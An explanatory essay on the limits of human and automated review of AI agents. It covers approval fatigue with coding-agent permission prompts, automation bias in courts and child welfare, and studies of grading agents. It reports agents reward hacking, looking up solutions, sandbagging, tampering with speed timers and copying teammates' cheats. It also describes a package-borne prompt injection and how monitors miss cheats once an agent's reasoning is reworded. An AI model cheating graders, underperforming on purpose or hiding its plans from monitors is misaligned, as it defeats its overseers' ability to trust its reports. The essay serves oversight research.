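The Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. Other reviewers gradually become less attentive over a long run of approvals, nearly all of which turn out fine.

### How attention wears away

Suppose a programmer uses an AI agent that asks permission before it runs a command. It asks 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, so the programmer sees about one dangerous request per working week. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a day. Glancing at it and clicking "approve" takes 3 seconds, or 10 minutes a day. A programmer who glances at every request and approves it saves seven and a half hours a week and makes the right decision on 99.9% of requests.

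A programmer may learn nothing from a bad approval. If the agent copies a password to a public website, nothing on the screen changes, and the harm may surface months later or never. A mistaken refusal is obvious at once because the work stalls. Security researchers call the resulting tendency to keep approving requests "approval fatigue". It can affect programmers who aren't lazy and don't much trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving.

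Even people who are trying to find bad cases miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, although they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

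Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't help at that error rate. If each reviewer has a 49% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two out of three spot it is 0.49² × (3 − 2 × 0.49), or 48.5%. In the students' data, misses rose as the researchers added votes. Acting on any single objection would catch more cancerous cells but also produce more false flags.

Reviewers are also more likely to choose an answer when it is presented as the default. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One plausible reason is that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation.

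A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

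Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 results, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks, though it remained after the researchers accounted for each task's difficulty.

Outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, and their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the AI agents received updates during the study, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.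 Without a count of the defects that got through, the figures are consistent with either less careful review or better code.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested human approval directly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and used to ask the user before most actions that could do damage. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team accounts. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each risky action.

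Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

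| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

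The testers caught fewer of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed than their catch rate on the rest would suggest. At that rate, they would have caught about 17. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through prompts fastest from the start. Unless the researchers randomized when each test appeared, that difference between testers could account for some of the drop.

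Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the classifier as a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's own explanations, which might contain a persuasive excuse. Because it can compare a command with what the user asked for, it is closer to an LLM reviewer than to a simple rule like the $10,000 limit on invoices. In the experiment, a model that saw only part of the record did better than people who mostly clicked through.

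Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad approval could not harm them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all used experts on tasks that matched their work, which suggests that programmers working on their own projects would do better than 13.6%.

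The danger was also visible in the command itself, which favours a classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, accepts that repeatedly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He describes an attack in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before running tests, using a second package that secretly steals data. The download command looks ordinary, so a classifier that reads it may not flag it, and a tired programmer would probably approve it too.

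Anthropic also did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier engineering post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, so its high catch rate probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison includes people working on their own projects, but they chose which mode to use and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the gap could overstate the classifier's benefit.

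These limits are unlikely to reverse a 75-percentage-point gap on commands like the ones tested, but they matter more for judging what a careful reviewer could do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing a command or a plan

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting a job, so they evidently do push back on some things.

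A user can compare an agent's stated plan with what they want, but a permission prompt may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear; some reports involved both.

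*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which hiding the effects of an action made reviewers perform worse. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an innocent name, so the problem is apparent only from how the agent made the file.

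The researchers randomly or otherwise evenly divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen.

 Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
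| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably miss a larger share in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare.

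The unit of review therefore plausibly explains part of the gap between 3% and 39%, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses the wrong tool. Most commands are safe steps in a job the user has already requested, so a 3% rejection rate might be about right. To test whether people notice danger more often in plans, researchers could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others.

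Users reviewing a plan know what they meant better than any classifier does. Anthropic reports in its engineering post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work may or may not include permission to overwrite its history, and the user can clarify that in a few words.

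### Hotline workers and a broken score

Some reviewers do resist faulty automated advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which calls to send for investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker who wants to close one needs a supervisor's approval.

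A fault temporarily made some database searches return zero, so the software displayed incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers sent 66% of all cases with the mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those given the label in error.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct, recalculated score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had visited the families, so their decisions are better evidence than the recalculated score, which is only another prediction.

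The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned the job before the score existed. Part of their advantage was access to data that the software had lost, so repairing the search would have achieved some of the same result. But the workers protected families from the fault until someone found it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it themselves if the tool had displayed its inputs.

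Workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases with the mandatory label, including many where the label was correct. The study doesn't show that most of their overrides were right.

### Judges and a working algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) could assess overrides more fully. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another offence.

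A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the judge had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 83 would be people the judge had detained, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

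By one estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and nearly 70% did no better than random choices. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges had similar experience to the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, which did not detectably improve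 results.

Grove and Meehl predicted a similar pattern of a few sound broken-leg overrides among many poor ones. But a court could not let only the best 10% of judges keep their discretion, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

The hotline workers had more to correct, because the score they saw was sometimes plainly wrong. They also spoke to callers and could search the records. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. An override is most likely to help when the check has failed in a way the reviewer can verify.

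### Planted errors, written reasons and lighter loads

Training alone does not prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Because the errors affected half of the cases, their rarity can't explain the lower score. Fluent, plausible advice misled some trained physicians who were free to ignore it.

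Airports and data-labelling firms already test attention with cases whose answers they know.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving a break, a different job or more training to reviewers who miss them.

Planted cases can also reduce the misses that rarity causes. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers, which people saw after labelling each one. The researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%, while keeping it at 20% among the rest. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest but raised more false alarms, mostly because they had become more willing to say "cancerous". That trade is worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

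The researchers also asked people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, combined nine answers per image, and used images with known answers to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for a majority of nine yes-or-no votes, while false alarms stayed at around 3%. Few organisations could afford nine reviewers for every permission prompt, but the method might suit rare, high-stakes decisions.

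Requiring reviewers to give reasons can backfire if they have to explain overrides but not approvals. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that they believed an AI had taken from company reports. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they reported an error accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An employer that demands a written explanation for every override is therefore likely to get fewer overrides, including fewer good ones. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals. If reviewers had to explain all 200 approvals a day, they would soon start copying the same text.

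Public pressure can also push reviewers toward the decision that looks safer. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Better displays don't always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Feedback may help more. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though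 practice may account for some of the gain.

The case for lighter workloads rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that studies have had mixed results on whether time pressure increases automation bias. But a filter that cuts the number of cases can also raise the share that are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, as in Anthropic's earlier tests. It would flag about 48 commands, 8 of them dangerous. The reviewer could spend several minutes on each and would find a real problem in one of every six, instead of one in 1,000, but would never see the two dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

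### When a review is more than a signature

A reviewer can improve on an automated check only by using a fact the check did not use or by noticing that it misused one. This takes access to the facts and time to look for them, and Cigna's doctors did not have that time at 1.2 seconds per refusal. The question put to the reviewer also has to draw on what the reviewer knows. "Did you mean to delete your colleagues' copies too?" does this, but a line of code with an "approve" button may not.

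Reviewers also need to be able to say no without losing an afternoon or annoying a manager. The hotline workers overrode the score even though they needed a supervisor's signature, but a much smaller burden deterred Beck's participants. Reviewers need to see bad cases often enough to recognise them, and to find out which of their decisions were wrong. When real bad cases are rare, an organisation can plant some to provide both practice and feedback.

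Reviewers who have time, files and authority can still miss errors if they look for only one kind. The Dutch officials had all three and used them to find reasons to reclaim money from parents. Reviewers whose employer counts only missed fraud, or only delays, will tend to make the kinds of mistakes it doesn't count.

To tell whether these conditions hold, the organisation has to know the right answer in some cases, either because it planted them or because someone has fully investigated a random sample. How often reviewers disagree with a check isn't enough. A user who rejects 3% of prompts may be correctly approving harmless commands or overlooking dangerous ones, and most of the judges who overrode the algorithm would have done better to follow it.

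## Grading AI agents: automated scores against expert readers

The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were glancing at isolated prompts in work that wasn't theirs. A programmer who maintains a software project reads the whole proposed change, knows the surrounding code, and has to live with the result. Comparing these programmers with the automated graders of AI agents is a better test of what an expert can add.

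### Tests, target states and scripts

Developers usually score AI agents automatically, because reading thousands of attempts takes too long. For a programming task, the grader runs tests that the agent normally can't see. If the task is to count the days between two dates, the tests might try five pairs of dates and compare the answers. For a hacking exercise, the grader may look for a target state, such as a server that has stopped responding, or for a secret string that the agent should only be able to get by breaking in. For other tasks, a script measures something such as a program's speed.

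All of these checks are rule-triggered, and they test only part of the task. An agent's code may count the days correctly for all five pairs and still go wrong across a leap day. An agent that can discover the five expected answers could store them and return them. It could also write code that works but is too tangled for anyone else to change safely. The grader would pass all three. The first is an honest mistake and the second is gaming, but whether the third is a failure depends on what the score is for.

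A failing score can also mislead. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 records of agents attempting hacking exercises. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, even though the agents may have been able to do the task.

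### Four maintainers and 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software. An agent writes a patch, a set of code changes, and the grader runs tests on it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared those tests with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

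The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their official code.

Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failures to check whether the tests rejected good work. These patches covered 27 problems, and a maintainer accepted a failed patch for only one of them. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that these tests rarely reject good patches. METR therefore assumed in its main results that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed.

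Averaged over the five models, the share of attempts that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had previously been merged. Some of the gap must therefore come from strict or inconsistent reviewing, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to 24.2 points.

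Those two gaps imply the average rates. The adjustment raised the acceptance rate, M, by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so M/0.68 − M = 10.7 and M is about 22.7%.

| | Passed the tests | Good enough for the maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After dividing by 0.68 | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

Of every 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23. If the maintainers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones, about 33 attempts were good enough. On that assumption, about 24 attempts, roughly four in ten of those that passed the tests, fell short of the maintainers' standard.

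The adjustment is less precise than its decimal places imply. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the gap could be anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap. The gap could also be understated, because dividing by 0.68 corrects only for good patches that the maintainers rejected. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad ones, the gap would be about 28 points.

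The gap also varied by project, though it was clear in all three. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR had only one maintainer from pytest, so that figure may reflect one strict reviewer more than the tests.

Whether automated tests or maintainers grade the work makes a big difference to some forecasts of AI progress. These forecasts rely on the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated this length at about 50 minutes using test results and about 8 minutes using maintainers' judgments. The two estimates are far apart, though neither is very stable because the tasks in this set are mostly short.

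### Broken code and bad style

METR's maintainers sorted the patches they refused into those that did not work, those that broke other code, and those that were poorly written. A patch that doesn't fix the problem fails by any standard, but a maintainer who refuses a patch because it fixes the problem in an ugly way is applying a requirement beyond what the tests measure. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as calling basic functional errors "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals.

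The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests but didn't work. Claude 4 Opus had hardly a better acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many of the problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it wrote patches whose only fault was code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

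METR also tried a more forgiving measure, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly finished. The rest came from patches that needed more work, though this measure doesn't separate broken patches from badly written ones.

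METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, looked more closely at a few patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. Only one of those four had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The staff estimated that repairs would take 26 minutes on average, for tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. In the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the later results don't depend on that complaint.

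These results may not apply to newer models, and METR does not present them as a limit on what the older ones could do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. No one seems to have repeated the study on later models. The closest work is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. Tests and language models then check solutions against those requirements. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

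One of those tasks shows why a maintainer might refuse code that works. The agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. A user would see no difference. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. A test of today's output can't detect this, because that output is correct.

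A language model can detect a problem once a maintainer has written down what to look for. In that sense, FrontierCode turns discretion into a rule. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in all. They spent part of that time testing their own criteria. Each one tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote an unusual but valid one to make sure it passed.

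Functional misses are easier to prevent, since better tests would catch many of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, while five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in the agent-led review. The two reviews differed most on tests too limited to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

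The engineers may have caught problems that the software missed, or they may just have been stricter. To guard against automation bias, OpenAI sensibly had them form their own view before they saw the software's analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would give an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### Searching the records for cheats

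Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the way work is graded. To guard against this, FrontierCode now gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation records for cheating. Each record lists everything the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output. There were far too many records for people to read, so CAISI had several language models read each one (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models received a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, a category for anything else, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average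 was at least 5. People then confirmed every successful cheat.

CAISI found two broad kinds of cheating. In one, the agent found an answer it was supposed to work out. On a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 found other people's solutions online three times, and o3, an older OpenAI model, did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a later version of the software that already contained the fix. In the other kind, the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 programming tasks this way, and several models produced the effect that a hacking exercise required without using the weakness it specified. Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common.

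Deciding whether an agent has cheated sometimes requires a person to decide what the rule was meant to be. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff started with deliberately overzealous AI reviewers, told for instance to flag any use of internet search, then read the flagged cases and refined the instructions. Cases where the models disagreed exposed unclear rules. CAISI was partly at fault. It had not told agents that they couldn't look up solutions to the hacking exercises, and another of its rules was so broad that it banned research any human expert would do.

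*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from CAISI, METR, AISI and other organisations, recommends reading some records before automating anything. It gives the example of a model that did surprisingly badly on hacking exercises. When the researchers read its failed attempts, they found that it was declining to take steps it described as too dangerous. They then searched all the records for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. A language model can handle the varied wording, but somebody first had to notice that refusals were the problem.

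CAISI acknowledges that its search may have missed cases. People checked the successful cheats that the models flagged, so the confirmed cases contain few false positives, but this check doesn't measure how many cases the search missed.

### METR's answer key

To measure how much such readers miss, an evaluator needs records whose true status is known. In 2025 METR published MALT, a collection of 10,919 such records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of them in full or in part to check the labels. The records they read included 103 cases in which an agent had evaded or ignored the limits of its task without being prompted to.

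To find cheating by AI agents, METR looked for implausibly good scores, searched for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and had language models classify some of the records. A person reviewed every suspected cheat before it went into the collection. METR then used the reviewed records to test language models as monitors.

The monitors were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent records, about as many as staff could handle during an evaluation. At that setting, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking. If 10 of 1,000 records contained reward hacking, it would flag about 9 of them along with about 50 innocent ones. A person could review those in a few days instead of reading all 1,000.

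The best monitor caught 78% of the examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Nearly all of these examples came from models that METR had instructed to underperform, and the sandbagging was often obvious. A model that quietly imitates a weaker one might leave no evidence in its record for a monitor or a person to find.

The monitors also missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent had interfered with how its program's speed was measured. The monitor, o4-mini, gave it a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with any timers. METR used other methods to find a few more obvious cheats that its monitors had passed.

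The 87% is limited evidence because METR's collection holds the cheats that people found through odd scores, keywords and earlier classifiers. A cheat with an ordinary score and innocent vocabulary would probably not be in it, so the monitors aren't penalised for missing it. METR expects that 6% of the 8,229 records it presumed innocent, or about 490, are mislabelled. Not all of those would be cheats, since its labels also cover behaviour such as giving up early, but 490 is large compared with the 103 it confirmed.

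### A detector for a millionth of a dollar

Cost alone is a strong argument for automated readers. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model on a laptop to recognise cheating in a public collection of agent records. They estimate that it costs about a millionth of a dollar to read each record, compared with roughly a cent for a large language model. At that price, a company could check everything its agents do.

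The table shows the share of cheats each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest records. The first row comes from the collection's creators.

| Detector | With the agent's written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three large language models, combined results | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, rerun by Belenky and colleagues | 71% | not tested |
| Small detector | 83% | 9% |
| Small detector, retrained without the reasoning | not applicable | 23% |

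On a broader measure, which covers every threshold setting, the small detector and GPT-5.4 performed about equally. The small detector did well only when it could read the agent's explanations of its actions. When another model reworded those explanations in neutral language and left the commands unchanged, the detector missed 7 of 30 cheats. An agent that had learned not to state its plans would be much harder to catch.

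The 83% may also be too high. The agents in this collection cheated because their instructions told them to, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The honest records apparently were not rewritten this way. The small detector may therefore have learned to recognise the rewriter's style as well as the cheating. GPT-5.4 had no training on these records, so it could not have learned that style from them.

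It is less clear whether detectors can find kinds of cheating that were not in their training examples. Belenky and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks, but the cheats were of the same kinds and came from the same three AI models as the training examples. The cheats in the collection fall into 11 categories, so a researcher could train a detector on ten and test it on the eleventh.

Large language models should catch unexpected cheating better than fixed rules do, because their instructions can be broad. CAISI's early language-model reviewers flagged any successful solution that differed from the intended one, so nobody had to predict how an agent might cheat. This approach also flags honest agents that found a different route, and people have to tell the two apart. To find out what these reviewers miss, someone who knows the task would have to carefully read a random sample of the records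 they passed. That evidence is missing, as it is for the language models that now moderate posts.

### One accepted cheat, many copies

A missed cheat spoils only one score when an agent works alone, but agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so the cheating can spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

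The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions. An automated check had usually labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

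| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the last row, the AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, all of which had passed the visible tests. This is the best result for an automated reader in any of these studies. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied the idea, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected", which is a reason not to rely on the AI reviewer alone.

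Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without seeing any teammate's work. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and no such message. But the next agent can also learn from a cheat in the file how to pass a test that honest code can't, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too. If so, reviewers should also remove rejected cheats from view, a remedy Vaid suggests testing.

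The habit only partly carried over to other work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

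The experiments were artificial. Every task had a test that honest work could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Language models, not people, confirmed which submissions were cheats, although the models didn't know which condition each submission came from.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get a false proof past the automated checker. The system filed every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and soon the team had "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

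The timing of a correction matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. Among agents who saw the warning, 20% went on to cheat when the cheat had no label yet, compared with 82% when the automated check had already accepted the cheat.

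## Where human review belongs when AI oversight is scaled up

A warning about a cheat is most useful before the automated check has accepted the cheat, so someone has to be looking at that piece of work at the time. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day can't have experts study them all, so it has to choose which ones people will see.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose 100 of the day's 100,000 actions are dangerous. The company could ask a person to approve every action. It could have people review only the actions a classifier flags. Or it could have people review the flagged actions and a random sample of the rest.

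The table assumes that the classifier catches 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and wrongly flags 400 harmless ones. A careful review takes five minutes and a glance takes three seconds.

| Design | Reviews per day | Hours of work | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything, at a glance | 100,000 | 83 | about 14 |
| People see only the flags | 490 | 41 | 90 |
| People see the flags and 100 random passed actions | 590 | 49 | 90, and now and then one more |

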